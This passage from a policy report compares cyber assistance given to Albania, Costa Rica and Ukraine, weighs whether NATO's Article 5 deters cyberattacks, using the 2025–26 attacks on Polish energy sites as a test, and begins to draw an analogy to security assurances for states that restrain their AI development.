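| Albania | Microsoft | Shortly after the attack of 15 July | Investigation and recovery, under contract |
| Albania | United States | Already there "for weeks" by 7 September | FBI team and other specialists |
| Albania | NATO | Statement after 55 days, visit after 68 | Political support, expert advice, coordination |
| Albania | United States | After 56 days | Sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry |
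| Albania | United States | After the second attack, on 9 September | Hunt-forward team of two dozen for three months |
| Albania | Israel | After three months | Agreement to cooperate on cyber defence |
| Albania | United States | After seven months | $25 million |
| Costa Rica | Spain | Soon after 17 April | 100,000 software licences and a technical team |
| Costa Rica | Israel | During the first response | Intelligence |
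| Costa Rica | Microsoft and Cisco | During the first response | Free tools |
| Costa Rica | United States | "Immediately", according to the White House official | FBI team |
| Costa Rica | United States | After 19 days | Rewards of up to $10 million and $5 million |
| Costa Rica | United States | After eleven months | $25 million, subject to approval by Congress |

### Did NATO membership make the difference?

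Albania's NATO membership visibly affected the diplomatic response. Thirty governments condemned the attack, and senior NATO officials went to Tirana. No alliance gave Costa Rica similar support.

It is much harder to see a difference in the practical help. The United States sent FBI specialists to both countries and promised them the same amount of money. Only Albania received a hunt-forward mission, but non-members receive those too. Spain's behaviour is especially hard to reconcile with the view that membership was decisive. It gave Costa Rica software and personnel. Eight weeks after the attack on Albania, its treaty ally, Spain declared that it "stands ready" to assist, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement on the Cyberattacks against Albania* (2022). Spain may have helped Albania privately, or Albania may not have needed its help, but the public record shows more Spanish help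 for Costa Rica, to which Spain had made no defence commitment.

Prior agreements explain this better. Costa Rica had already made arrangements with Spain, Israel, Microsoft and Cisco, and its officials knew whom to call. Albania hired Microsoft after the attack. It agreed on closer cooperation with Israel's cyber agency only in October, when Prime Minister Rama visited Israel (The Algemeiner, *Albania's Prime Minister in Israel to Foster Cybersecurity Cooperation*, 2022).

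The type of attacker also mattered. The United States could condemn and sanction the Iranian government, but Conti was a criminal gang whose leaders it had yet to find, so it offered rewards. If the attackers had switched targets, the United States might well have switched its responses too.

Both victims were also useful to Washington. Albania had taken in the MEK at the request of the United States and the UN, after Romania declined because it feared the consequences, so the United States bore some responsibility for the quarrel that made Albania a target. When reporters asked why Costa Rica was getting money ahead of other ransomware victims, the White House official repeatedly mentioned the war in Ukraine and also cited competition with China in Latin America. Chaves believed his country's support for Ukraine might have contributed to the attacks.

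Two cases cannot separate these explanations, but they show that a country can get substantial help without a military alliance if it has friends able to help and has made arrangements with them. A restraining state could copy the arrangements, but it would find it harder to become important to Washington, and that importance can fade. In July 2023, five months after the American grant, Rama complained at a NATO summit event that Congress was "not being fully supportive" with money for cyber defence. The Record's *Albania’s PM complains US is not providing country with cyberdefense funds* (2023) quotes his explanation that a problem sometimes stops being one for others when it is "not any more in the news".

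## What does the cyber assistance given to Ukraine show about help without a treaty?

Ukraine has received more cyber help than any NATO ally, although no country had promised to defend it. Ukraine agreed in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory. Russia, the United States and Britain pledged not to attack it, and to seek UN Security Council action on its behalf if an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons. Russia broke its pledge not to attack when it annexed Crimea in 2014. The pledge to seek Security Council action did not cover cyberattacks or a conventional invasion.

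### Before and during the invasion

In December 2021, as Russian troops gathered on the border, US Cyber Command sent a hunt-forward team to Ukraine, as it later did to Albania. The team was one of the largest of its kind that the command had deployed. It left before the invasion of 24 February 2022 and continued to help remotely.

Companies provided much of the help that followed. Hours before the invasion, Microsoft detected a new data-wiping program on Ukrainian networks, warned the government and updated its antivirus software to recognise it. According to NATO CCDCOE's *Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026), Microsoft also set up an encrypted, round-the-clock channel to the government and gave technical support worth more than half a billion dollars.

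Until a week before the invasion, Ukrainian law barred the government from keeping data on commercial cloud servers. After the law changed, Amazon moved critical government data to data centres elsewhere in Europe, beyond the range of Russian missiles. Russian forces later seized data centres and network equipment in occupied Kherson, which showed that records kept in Ukraine were in danger.

About an hour before the ground invasion, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that linked customers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe to a satellite run by the American company Viasat. The Ukrainian armed forces were among the customers. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. Musk replied within hours that the service was switched on, and the first terminals arrived on 28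 February. Fedorov later called Starlink "the blood of our entire communication infrastructure".

Musk could act quickly because he did not have to consult anyone, which also meant nobody could hold him to the decision later.

### Putting the help in order

The Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative, a group of mostly American companies and volunteers, formed soon after the invasion to match Ukrainian requests with firms that could meet them. Alatalu reports that it brought together more than 50 organisations and delivered over $40 million in aid to 24 Ukrainian entities. The aid consisted of 2,600 cyber defence tools and 1,600 training sessions. That is an average of about $1.7 million per recipient, which is useful to a ministry or a power company but small compared with Microsoft's contribution.

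Governments took longer to organise. The IT Coalition, which Estonia and Luxembourg launched in September 2023, strengthens the Ukrainian military's computing, communications and cyber security. Alatalu counts ten European members.

The Tallinn Mechanism coordinates civilian cyber assistance to Ukraine. Officials drew up the plan in Tallinn in May 2023, and ten governments formally endorsed it on 20 December: the United States, Canada, Britain, Denmark, Estonia, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. A few days earlier, attackers had crippled Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company. OODA Loop's *The "Tallinn Mechanism" is Designed to Enhance Civilian Cyber Assistance to Ukraine* reprints the founding statement and press coverage. Ukraine lists what it needs, and the members divide the requests among themselves to avoid duplicating aid. Ukraine has since received threat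 detection tools, training in incident response and expert advice.

The founding statement of the Tallinn Mechanism does not promise any of this. The members "intend to improve coordination and delivery", and the Mechanism "aims to" help Ukraine defend itself. Estonia warned in its announcement that Ukraine would need substantial help for several years, and that Russian cyber operations would probably continue well after any formal end to the fighting. Even so, the founding statement sets no budget or minimum contribution, and a member can stop giving without breaking any commitment.

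### How dependent Ukraine became

Between August and October 2025, NATO CCDCOE surveyed and interviewed 39 people from 21 Ukrainian organisations across government, the military, private companies and civil society. Over 85% of the organisations, or about eighteen, relied heavily on American technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Cloudflare, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. The sample is small, as NATO CCDCOE acknowledges, but a larger survey would be unlikely to find that Ukraine could manage without these companies.

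Respondents mentioned the risk of lock-in most often. Officials had chosen suppliers in an emergency, and several technical experts said that switching would now mean rebuilding whole systems. Many state IT systems were already tied to one supplier by 2024, when the Ukrainian cabinet adopted rules to prevent such dependence.

Money was another worry, because much of the early help came through emergency programmes or corporate charity that the donors had explicitly described as temporary. Organisations have built their defences around donated software and may be unable to pay for it when the donations end. A restraining state that accepted free defensive tools could face the same problem a few years later.

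Respondents were less troubled by having their data abroad. Most thought Russian missiles and hackers were a greater danger to data kept in Ukraine than foreign courts were to data kept abroad, and one government official called foreign cloud services "a pragmatic necessity".

Personal contacts often worked better than official channels, and much of the coordination happened on Signal and WhatsApp. Estonian officials had a similar experience in 2007. These contacts are quick to use but can fail when someone changes jobs. NATO CCDCOE therefore advises governments to negotiate standing agreements with technology companies before a crisis, covering equipment, licences, prices and help with moving data.

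### What the United States halted in 2025

Alatalu writes that in early 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, abruptly halted Cyber Command's cyber security assistance to Ukraine. Other accounts differ. The Record reported on 28 February that Hegseth had ordered the command to stop planning operations against Russia, including offensive ones. Such an order might have helped Russian hackers, but it would not have withdrawn anyone defending a Ukrainian network.

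The Pentagon denied even that, stating on 4 March that Hegseth had neither cancelled nor delayed any cyber operation against malicious Russian targets. In May Don Bacon, the Republican chair of a House subcommittee on cyber issues, said there had been a one-day pause, which he considered normal during negotiations. His account is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's denial. None of these statements confirms that the United States stopped defensive cyber help, so this report treats Alatalu's claim as unproven.

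Other American support clearly did stop. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid, including that of USAID, the US aid agency, which had been paying to protect Ukrainian infrastructure from cyberattacks. The agency closed that July. In early March 2025 the administration suspended weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing, days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office. It restored both about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. It is unclear whether the suspension covered warnings about cyberattacks.

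NATO CCDCOE's respondents, answering later in 2025, still described the United States as Ukraine's dominant partner in cyber defence, though they may have been thinking of the whole war. But the risk of interruption returned in October 2026, when American officials threatened to stop telling Ukraine about Russian missile launches, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). Trump said on 14 October that Washington was still sharing intelligence.

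### Limits on Starlink and Starshield

The best-documented case of a supplier restricting something Ukraine had come to rely on involves satellite internet, which is a means of communication rather than a cyber defence tool. In October 2022 Musk announced that SpaceX would no longer pay for the service, then changed his mind within days. Governments, including those of the United States and Poland, took over much of the cost. Musk also declined to activate coverage for a Ukrainian attack on Russia's Black Sea fleet.

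Paying for Starlink did not remove the risk of losing it. Euromaidan Press' *Starlink crackdown cripples Russians* recounts that the United States threatened to disconnect Starlink in February 2025 to make Ukraine sign a deal on its minerals. Musk called the original report of this threat false.

A year later SpaceX used its control in Ukraine's favour. Russian units had been attaching smuggled terminals to drones, and in early 2026 the company imposed speed limits to stop them. Ukraine and SpaceX also disconnected every unregistered terminal, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Within days, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert reported that Russian assaults had stalled in several places. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) explains that Ukrainian drones kept working because they had access to Starshield, the version SpaceX built for government customers.

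On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian drones began losing their Starshield connections when they flew faster than about 160 km/h. The next day the cut-off fell to between 60 and 80 km/h, and a day later it rose again. Ukraine's defence minister then announced that the service was back to its normal speed (RFE/RL, *Starlink Speed Restored, Says Ukrainian Defense Minister*). Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026) reports that the limit had returned by 12 November. Zelensky said interceptor drones could no longer catch Russia's jet-powered drones and that some of these had already hit their targets.

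*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) quotes two military sources who said Ukraine had lost many strike drones and cancelled some missions. One of them, a senior member of the military, said the speed limits applied only over occupied land and concluded that someone had made a political decision.

The accounts of who made it conflict:

- Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters in October that the order came from inside the White House. A senior US official replied that "no such request was ever made by the president", which does not rule out somebody else there.
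- People familiar with the matter told CBS that the decision was Musk's, according to CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*.
- Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield. He did accuse Ukraine of breaking the terms of the civilian service by using it for lethal attacks, and said SpaceX had closed this "loophole", as Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, recounts.
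- In November, Zelensky said, SpaceX denied that there were any restrictions and blamed "some kind of technical issue".

The first two accounts might both be true if SpaceX restricted the civilian service and the government restricted the military one. A technical fault is the least convincing explanation, because it would be unlikely to follow the boundary of Russian-occupied territory for weeks. The timing also suggests a political reason, since Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries. He blamed the bombing for high energy prices before the midterm elections, and The Straits Times describes a tense meeting on the subject in Miami five days before the first limits.

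Nobody has settled the matter officially. Nine US senators, four of them Republicans, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to find out whether American officials had approved the disruption or known of it in advance. In their letter, which Anadolu's *US senators seek Pentagon watchdog probe into reported Starshield disruptions in Ukraine* summarises, they also raised the danger to Americans working in Ukraine. The inspector general declined to investigate. ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) gives the reason as its being a contractual matter, and Meduza's *Pentagon watchdog declines to investigate Starlink outages in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the office referred the senators to the Air Force and Space Force. At the start of December it was still unclear who had imposed the cap, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Who capped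 Ukraine's Starshield?*

Ukraine has no good substitute for Starlink. The head of Eutelsat, a European satellite company, has acknowledged that it cannot replace Starlink there, and the EU's planned network will not be ready until the early 2030s. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said that Washington knew Ukraine and other European countries were "simply not able to protect our citizens" without these satellites (quoted in Cook, 2026, *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield*). Ukraine is now looking for workarounds, while NATO allies want their own systems (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*).

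### How much did outside help matter?

Many analysts expected Russian hackers to cut off electricity and communications across Ukraine in the first days of the war. The attack on Viasat came closest to this, but the wider collapse did not happen, and foreign help is only one possible reason.

Ukraine also had a great deal of practice. Hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015 and to part of Kyiv a year later, and NotPetya struck in 2017. Engineers who had been through these attacks knew how to run a network by hand and rebuild it afterwards. The country's institutions were less ready. The government admitted in its 2021 strategy that it had no effective model for working with private companies, and NATO CCDCOE thinks trust among specialists made up for the missing rules.

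Russia's choices probably mattered too. Its leaders seem to have expected a short war, after which they would have wanted Ukraine's networks intact. Once the war dragged on, missiles could destroy a power station more reliably than malicious code. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on guesses about Russian intentions. Russia also did not hold back entirely. In April 2022 Russian military hackers tried to black out an area with about two million inhabitants. Ukraine's response team stopped them with help from Microsoft and the Slovak firm ESET. It is impossible to know whether the team would have succeeded alone.

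Foreign help also did not prevent every serious attack. In December 2023, after nearly two years of assistance, an attack on Kyivstar left millions of people without mobile service, some for days. A year later, another attack took the justice ministry's registers, including property and company records, offline for weeks.

An overwhelming majority of NATO CCDCOE's respondents said international partnerships had significantly improved their defences. They were in a good position to know, but they also had reason to praise the donors they depended on.

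Outside help mattered most clearly where Ukraine had no equivalent of its own. Without foreign companies, it could not have built a satellite network after the Viasat attack or found safe data centres abroad. These also protected it against bombing and occupation, so they would have been valuable regardless of how many cyberattacks Russia attempted. The effects of Ukrainian skill and foreign help are much harder to separate in the daily work of finding and removing intruders. Outside help was probably necessary to keep the state running as well as it did, but it would have achieved far less in a country without Ukraine's experience.

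### Help without an assurance

This assistance was not a positive security assurance, because nobody had promised it beforehand or had to continue it. Ukraine has since obtained some firmer commitments. Britain and other partners have signed ten-year security agreements with it since January 2024, many of which cover cyber security, and it has had access to the EU's reserve of private response firms since June 2026. But the most important help came before these commitments, when foreign governments and companies were free to refuse.

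Donors had strong reasons to help Ukraine. The war was the largest in Europe since 1945, the public broadly sympathised with Ukraine, and most of the donors already feared Russia. NATO CCDCOE notes that companies were expanding their market as well as providing security assistance, and that Ukraine became a proving ground for their technology. Donors would have few of these reasons to help a small state after a quiet attack on its hospitals. Costa Rica received a fraction of the help that Ukraine did.

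Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence of what outsiders can do for a country under cyberattack, but it gives little reason to expect that they will do the same for another country. It also shows how little a recipient can do when unpromised help stops. Ukrainian officials spent 14 and 15 October telephoning the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon for an explanation. They had no agreed procedure to invoke and no right to advance notice of a change. If the inspector general was right that the dispute was contractual, the relevant contract was presumably between the Pentagon and SpaceX, and Ukraine is not a party to it. A state that wanted to rely on such a service would need to be named in the contract or have a guarantor obliged to enforce it on the state's behalf.

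## Have collective defence promises deterred cyberattacks?

In the twelve years since the Wales summit, no cyberattack has led NATO to invoke Article 5 or an EU member to invoke the EU's mutual defence clause. The promises may have deterred the most serious attacks, or perhaps nobody was going to attempt them. Smaller attacks on allies have continued, and by most counts they have increased.

Fear of Article 5 gives an attacker good reason not to cut power to an ally's capital, but little reason to stop stealing email or flooding websites with traffic. It may even do more of both because they are safer. A promise could therefore prevent the worst attacks while the total number stays the same or rises.

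Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm an attacker in response to an attack. Deterrence by denial means making attacks so likely to fail that they are not worth the effort. Article 5 relies mainly on the threat of punishment, while the Cyber Defence Pledge and the various response teams contribute to denial. Punishment deters only an attacker that expects the allies to identify it and agree on a response, but a well-defended network can stop attackers even if nobody identifies them. If attacks on allies did less damage after 2014, the reason might therefore be better defences, such as stronger passwords, rather than the threat of punishment.

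### What the data can show

Nobody appears to have published the most useful test, which would compare attacks on allies with attacks on similar countries outside any alliance, before and after 2014. Researchers have compiled several datasets of cyber incidents, but mostly for other purposes.

The best-known academic collection is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which covers operations between pairs of rival states. Ryan Maness and four colleagues described its second version for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They used news and technical reports to identify 433 incidents between 2000 and 2020. Spying made up 61% of these, simple disruption 28% and more serious damage 10.7%. They also rated each incident's severity from one (probing a network) to ten (mass deaths). A few incidents scored five or six, and none scored above six.

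No country in the data has suffered an attack at level seven or above, including Ukraine, Pakistan and Vietnam, which NATO has never promised to defend. If Article 5 were the main reason attacks stayed below level seven, at least one unprotected country should have suffered a worse one, so something else must explain much of the restraint. It would be useful to check whether the few incidents at levels five and six fell mostly on unprotected countries, although so few cases could not prove much.

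The dataset leaves out attacks by criminals, so it would not count one like the attack on Costa Rica, and it misses any that stayed secret. Between versions 1.5 and 2.0, the researchers added later years and rebuilt the collection, which raised the total from 266 incidents to 433. Recorded incidents against Britain rose by 333% and those against Turkey by 175%. Because the dataset changed, these figures do not show that attacks on the two NATO members multiplied after the Wales summit.

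EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024), from a European research project, is much larger, with 2,889 incidents from January 2000 to May 2024. Its coverage also changed in February 2023, when EuRepoC began including every cyber incident it found against critical infrastructure, whoever was responsible, so a rise in recorded incidents after that date may partly reflect the new rule. Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn, in *The University of Maryland’s Cyber Events Database 2.0*, complain more generally that existing datasets are often narrow, proprietary or unclear about how their compilers classified events.

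Healey (2024) is more hopeful about measurement. Researchers can observe nuclear deterrence only when it fails, but cyberattacks between states are frequent enough to show a trend. If they became less frequent and less severe, defensive measures might be working.

Cyberattacks on NATO members have recently become more frequent. Desmarais (2025), in *Russian cyberattacks against NATO members up 25% in a year, analysis shows*, reports Microsoft figures showing that Ukraine was still Russia's main target, but the other nine countries in the top ten were all NATO members. The United States received 20% of Russia's attacks, Britain 12% and Germany 6%. Poland counted 270,000 cyberattacks in 2025, two and a half times as many as the year before, according to WSB-TV. Most of these must have been minor incidents, so the total is a poor measure of their severity.

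An earlier Microsoft report allows a rough comparison between protected and unprotected countries. *Russia Continuing Cyberthreats Against NATO Countries*, published by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, quotes the report's finding that 48% of hostile Russian activity in 2023 targeted Ukraine and 36% targeted NATO members. The alliance then had 31 members, so the average ally faced far less of this activity than Ukraine did. This is consistent with Article 5 deterring Russia, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine could also explain the difference. Microsoft can count only the attacks it detects, and its customers are not a random sample of the world's networks.

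FP Analytics (2025) counts 727 attacks on critical infrastructure in NATO states between 2020 and 2024. It finds that publicly reported attacks of this kind rose by 668% worldwide after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An increase among allies could therefore be part of a global one, and NATO membership might have made it smaller.

Research on conventional alliances suggests that any deterrent effect on cyberattacks would be modest. The type of alliance that deters best lowers the predicted probability of a militarised dispute by only about 18%, and only weaker states defended by a major power benefit. Estonia and Albania fit that description. But an effect of this size on cyberattacks would be almost impossible to detect, because a new version of the same dataset can raise the recorded total by more than 60%.

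### The attack on Polish energy sites

Cyberattacks on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025, during a spell of cold and snow, were the most serious recent test of deterrence. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, investigated, and its *Energy Sector Incident Report* compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

At least 30 wind and solar farms were among the targets. Each had a firewall that could be reached from the internet and did not require a second proof of identity. Once past it, the attackers used factory-default passwords to log in to the control equipment. They loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted all the files on others. The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

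The attackers also tried to wipe the computers of a heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers, but the plant's security software blocked the wiper. Intruders had been exploring the plant's network since March, although CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same people. A different wiper hit a manufacturing company, and CERT Polska thinks an AI language model probably wrote most of that wiper. Its method of overwriting files was apparently meant to save time but was slower than overwriting them completely.

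In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reported another attack, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's water. Staff responded quickly, and residents did not lose their heating. The attackers had got in through a private mobile network whose settings let any connected device communicate with any other. CERT Polska knew of no earlier real attack that had used this route, and it found that many Polish organisations had the same settings.

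The politicians' accounts differ somewhat from the investigators'. The Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026), from 15 January, claims there was "no blackout or other negative consequences". That is too generous, given the ruined controllers and the stopped turbine. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that 500,000 people would have lost electricity if the attacks had succeeded, according to Insurance Journal's *Polish Premier Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Energy Facilties* (2026). But CERT Polska found that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the grid. Tusk may have been thinking of the large plant, which has about 500,000 heating customers.

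This was a clear escalation, and WSB-TV reports that it was believed to be unprecedented among NATO and EU members. But it was probably not an armed attack by allied governments' published standards, since nobody died and essential services kept running.

### Six months to a response

Within three weeks, Tusk blamed groups directly linked to the Russian services. Identifying which service was harder. CERT Polska found that the attackers used some of the same servers and routers as a group called Static Tundra, which analysts link to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. The Hacker News (2026) notes that two security firms, ESET and Dragos, had attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group, Sandworm. CERT Polska saw some resemblance between the main wiper and Sandworm's earlier tools, but not enough to establish who was responsible.

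On 13 July 2026, more than six months after the attack, the EU publicly blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for sabotaging Polish heat and power plants. EEAS's *Cyber / Russia* sets out the accusation and the sanctions on nine people and four entities, which EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) calls the EU's largest package of cyber sanctions so far. The EU says those sanctioned include officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, along with criminals, hacktivists and companies, but it mentions no FSB officers.

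Germany, France and Finland were among the countries that summoned Russia's ambassadors, according to Digi.no's *Nato fordømmer russiske dataangrep*. Poland welcomed the sanctions and promised, in its government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026), to keep using "all available diplomatic tools" with its allies. It had also been preparing a domestic law with stricter security requirements.

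NATO responded the same day with its *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026). HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities* reproduces the full text. The allies condemned Russia's "persistent malicious cyber activities" and called on it to stop. They took note of the British and EU accusations without making a joint finding about any particular attack, much as they had over Albania in 2022. They did not mention Poland or Article 5.

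The allies also said they had strengthened their framework for using cyber effects in NATO operations. They said they were ready to use "the full range of capabilities" and to respond "at a time and in a manner of our choosing". The statement left every option open but included no penalty for what Russia had already done.

The Council had issued a similar condemnation a year earlier. In NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2025), the allies recognised that Estonia, France, Britain and the United States had recently attributed cyberattacks to the GRU. That statement did not prevent the more destructive attack on Poland five months later, though nobody knows what Russia would have done without it.

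Denial had mixed results in Poland. Security software stopped the wiper at the large plant, but default passwords made the wind and solar farms easy to attack, and no threat of a collective response could have made up for that weakness.

### Why a missing catastrophe proves little

Successful deterrence is hard to study because no attack takes place. To know that Article 5 had stopped a Russian cyber operation, researchers would need evidence that Russia had considered the operation and decided against it because of Article 5. Any record of that decision would be in Russian archives.

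Many operations also go undetected. Intruders can stay inside a power company's network for years without damaging anything, either to spy or to be ready for a war. The public record would then show no grave attack on an ally, even if someone had prepared one.

*Three Essays on International Cyber Threats*, a dissertation based on worldwide data from 1990 to 2011, found that states became more likely targets as their income per person and their armed forces grew. NATO includes many rich countries with large militaries, so simply comparing allies with other countries could make it look as though Article 5 attracted attacks. The data end before the Wales summit, so they cannot show whether the summit changed anything.

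Allies' own actions may also provoke attacks. In *Catching Sandworm*, McManus's working hypotheses are that Russia steps up its cyberattacks when NATO states support Ukraine and when they criticise or sanction Moscow. If either is right, attacks on allies could rise for reasons unrelated to the strength of the promise. Iran's second attack on Albania, after Albania broke off relations, may be an example.

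Article 5 has also had nuclear weapons and large armies behind it since long before 2014. A government that considered killing hundreds of people in an allied country would have feared a military response whether or not the leaders had mentioned cyberattacks at the Wales summit. This makes it very hard to isolate what the cyber promise added to the alliance's protection.

An alliance could reduce successful attacks by improving its members' defences rather than by making attackers fear punishment. Governments with cyber forces often help partners build their own, partly because attackers can use a weak ally's network to get into the other members' networks.

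### Three explanations for the pattern

Soesanto's *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* describes the scholarly debate as "a melting pot of ideas, concepts, and experiments". Three positions in that debate make different predictions about whom states attack and how severely.

| Position | Gravest attacks | Lesser attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold works | Rarer against allies than against unprotected states | Common, because attackers move below the threshold |
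| Cyberspace is a constant contest | Threats may still deter them | Continue until someone actively disrupts the attackers |
| Cyberattacks achieve little | Rare against everyone | Mostly spying and nuisance |

**The threshold works.** *The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay published by the U.S. Army, gives one version of this argument. It relies on the "stability-instability paradox", the idea that nuclear powers avoid major wars with one another and so compete in smaller ways. The essay says they now use cyber operations where they once used minor physical clashes. On this account, nuclear weapons do more to keep attacks below the threshold than NATO's statements about cyberattacks do.

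Attackers have some reason to believe that a serious attack would bring a response. In a survey experiment, Americans were more willing to retaliate for a cyberattack when the United States had a duty to defend the victim and when people had died.

The best evidence for this position is that no NATO member is known to have suffered a blackout from a cyberattack like the one in Ukraine in 2015. But Russia was already fighting Ukraine, so it had reasons to attack Ukrainian power companies that did not apply to Poland or Germany.

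The Polish case is harder to explain this way. The attackers tried to wipe the computers of a plant that heats a large population in midwinter, and security software stopped them rather than their own caution. If they believed this was safely below the threshold, the threshold leaves a great deal unprotected. CERT Polska thinks they also had enough access to disrupt generation at the wind and solar farms, but they did not do so. The reason could have been restraint, haste or a poor understanding of the equipment.

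NATO officials have argued that a vague threshold keeps adversaries well below it. *The Lawful Losers*, published by the US Marine Corps University, argues instead that adversaries often interpret ambiguity as hesitation, because cyberattacks are fast and hard to see. The Polish attack suggests that Russia, at least, is not staying well below the threshold.

**Cyberspace is a constant contest.** The American scholars Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue that states are always in contact through their networks, so a government that waits for a serious attack before retaliating will keep losing ground. They argue that it should constantly look for intruders and disrupt their operations. The United States adopted much of this thinking in 2018, and its hunt-forward missions are one result.

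Supporters of this position correctly predict that lesser attacks will continue despite threats and condemnations, but they have less evidence that their remedy works. The United States has practised constant contest for longer than any ally, yet in 2025 it still received a larger share of Russia's attacks than any other NATO member. It might have received even more otherwise, but supporters of this approach, like supporters of Article 5, cannot point to attacks that did not happen.

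Not everyone accepts that deterrence has failed against smaller attacks. *Beyond Denial*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, criticises deterrence "denialism" and sets out practical ways to deter states, companies and individuals. Its supporters could fairly say that NATO has hardly tried punishing attacks below the threshold, since sanctions imposed six months later are a weak test of whether punishment deters.

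**Cyberattacks achieve little.** On this view, states hold back because cyberattacks are a poor way to get what they want. Maness and colleagues found that only 2.8% of the incidents in their data, or about twelve, led the victim to make a concession. Most of the incidents were spying, which does not aim at concessions, so the figure understates how often coercion works. But even if all twelve concessions followed disruptive or damaging attacks, only about 7% of those attacks would have succeeded.

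The political scientists Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov studied the wars in Ukraine and Syria and found that cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting. Russia's reliance on missiles to destroy Ukrainian power stations suggests the same.

This is the best explanation for why none of the attacks in the data was very severe, because it applies equally to countries with and without allies. It works less well for Poland. Russia can fire missiles at Ukrainian power stations but has not bombed Polish ones, and Article 5 is surely part of the reason. If conventional attacks on allies are too dangerous, cyberattacks may be the most destructive option left, even if they are unreliable. The attackers also may not have wanted a concession from Poland, and may instead have meant to punish it for helping Ukraine or to find out how NATO would react.

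Article 5 therefore probably adds some protection against a cyberattack that would kill many people, because it would resemble the bombing that the alliance already deters. There is little sign that Article 5 reduces lesser attacks. If the most serious attacks have been rare mainly because they were difficult and not very useful, those constraints will weaken as the attacks become easier and more effective, even if every promise stays in force.

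## Where does the comparison with AI fail?

Article 5 seems to do little to prevent lesser cyberattacks, so a restraining state would value a similar promise mainly for the help it brought. An AI assurance would differ from the cyber promises in six main ways, some of which mean the state may not be able to count on that help.

### Giving up strength instead of building it

NATO expects its members to strengthen their own defences, and they promised to do so in the Cyber Defence Pledge. An AI guarantor would instead ask a state to forgo a source of strength. If the promised help never came, a NATO ally would still have the defences it had built, but a state that had agreed not to develop an AI technology might face an attacker using it.

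The nuclear umbrella is a closer precedent. The United States has long promised to defend allies such as Japan, South Korea and Germany, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and this helped persuade them not to build their own. But South Korea still started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay, and gave it up under American pressure.

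Guarantors can make such promises more believable by spending money on them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, gives the example of a nuclear base in a foreign country, which the guarantor pays to build and then to maintain. An AI guarantor could similarly keep specialists and computers in the state that is exercising restraint.

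The nuclear umbrella has to deter only a few potential attackers, because only nine states have nuclear weapons. AI capabilities spread much faster than nuclear weapons have. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other developers would match the hacking skill of its Mythos Preview model within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release their models without safeguards. A restraining state might then face criminal gangs using such models, and gangs have little to fear from a guarantor's retaliation.

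The state would therefore need good defences of its own as well as a powerful ally. The bargain would not stop it from building them, so it could sign a pledge much like NATO's. It would still depend on foreign suppliers, as Ukraine does.

### Protectors that are also threats

NATO's founders chose one another partly because they feared the same country. A state that restrains its own AI development has most cause to fear the governments best equipped to defend it against AI-enabled attack, the United States and China, because the capabilities they would use to defend it could also be used to attack it.

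Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, examine the American half of this problem by asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They want to reduce the risk that a frightened rival would start a war to stop American AI development. They describe a negative security assurance to rivals, but a restraining state would want the same assurance from its guarantor before relying on any promise of help.

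Private diplomatic assurances are weak evidence of good intentions because a hostile government can give them as easily as a friendly one. Governments usually try to overcome this by doing something costly. Patell and Guest explain why that may fail if one country expects to gain overwhelming power from AI:

- **Money spent up front.** This is convincing only if an aggressive government would refuse to spend as much. But an aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding a war until its AI is ready, so it would pay too.
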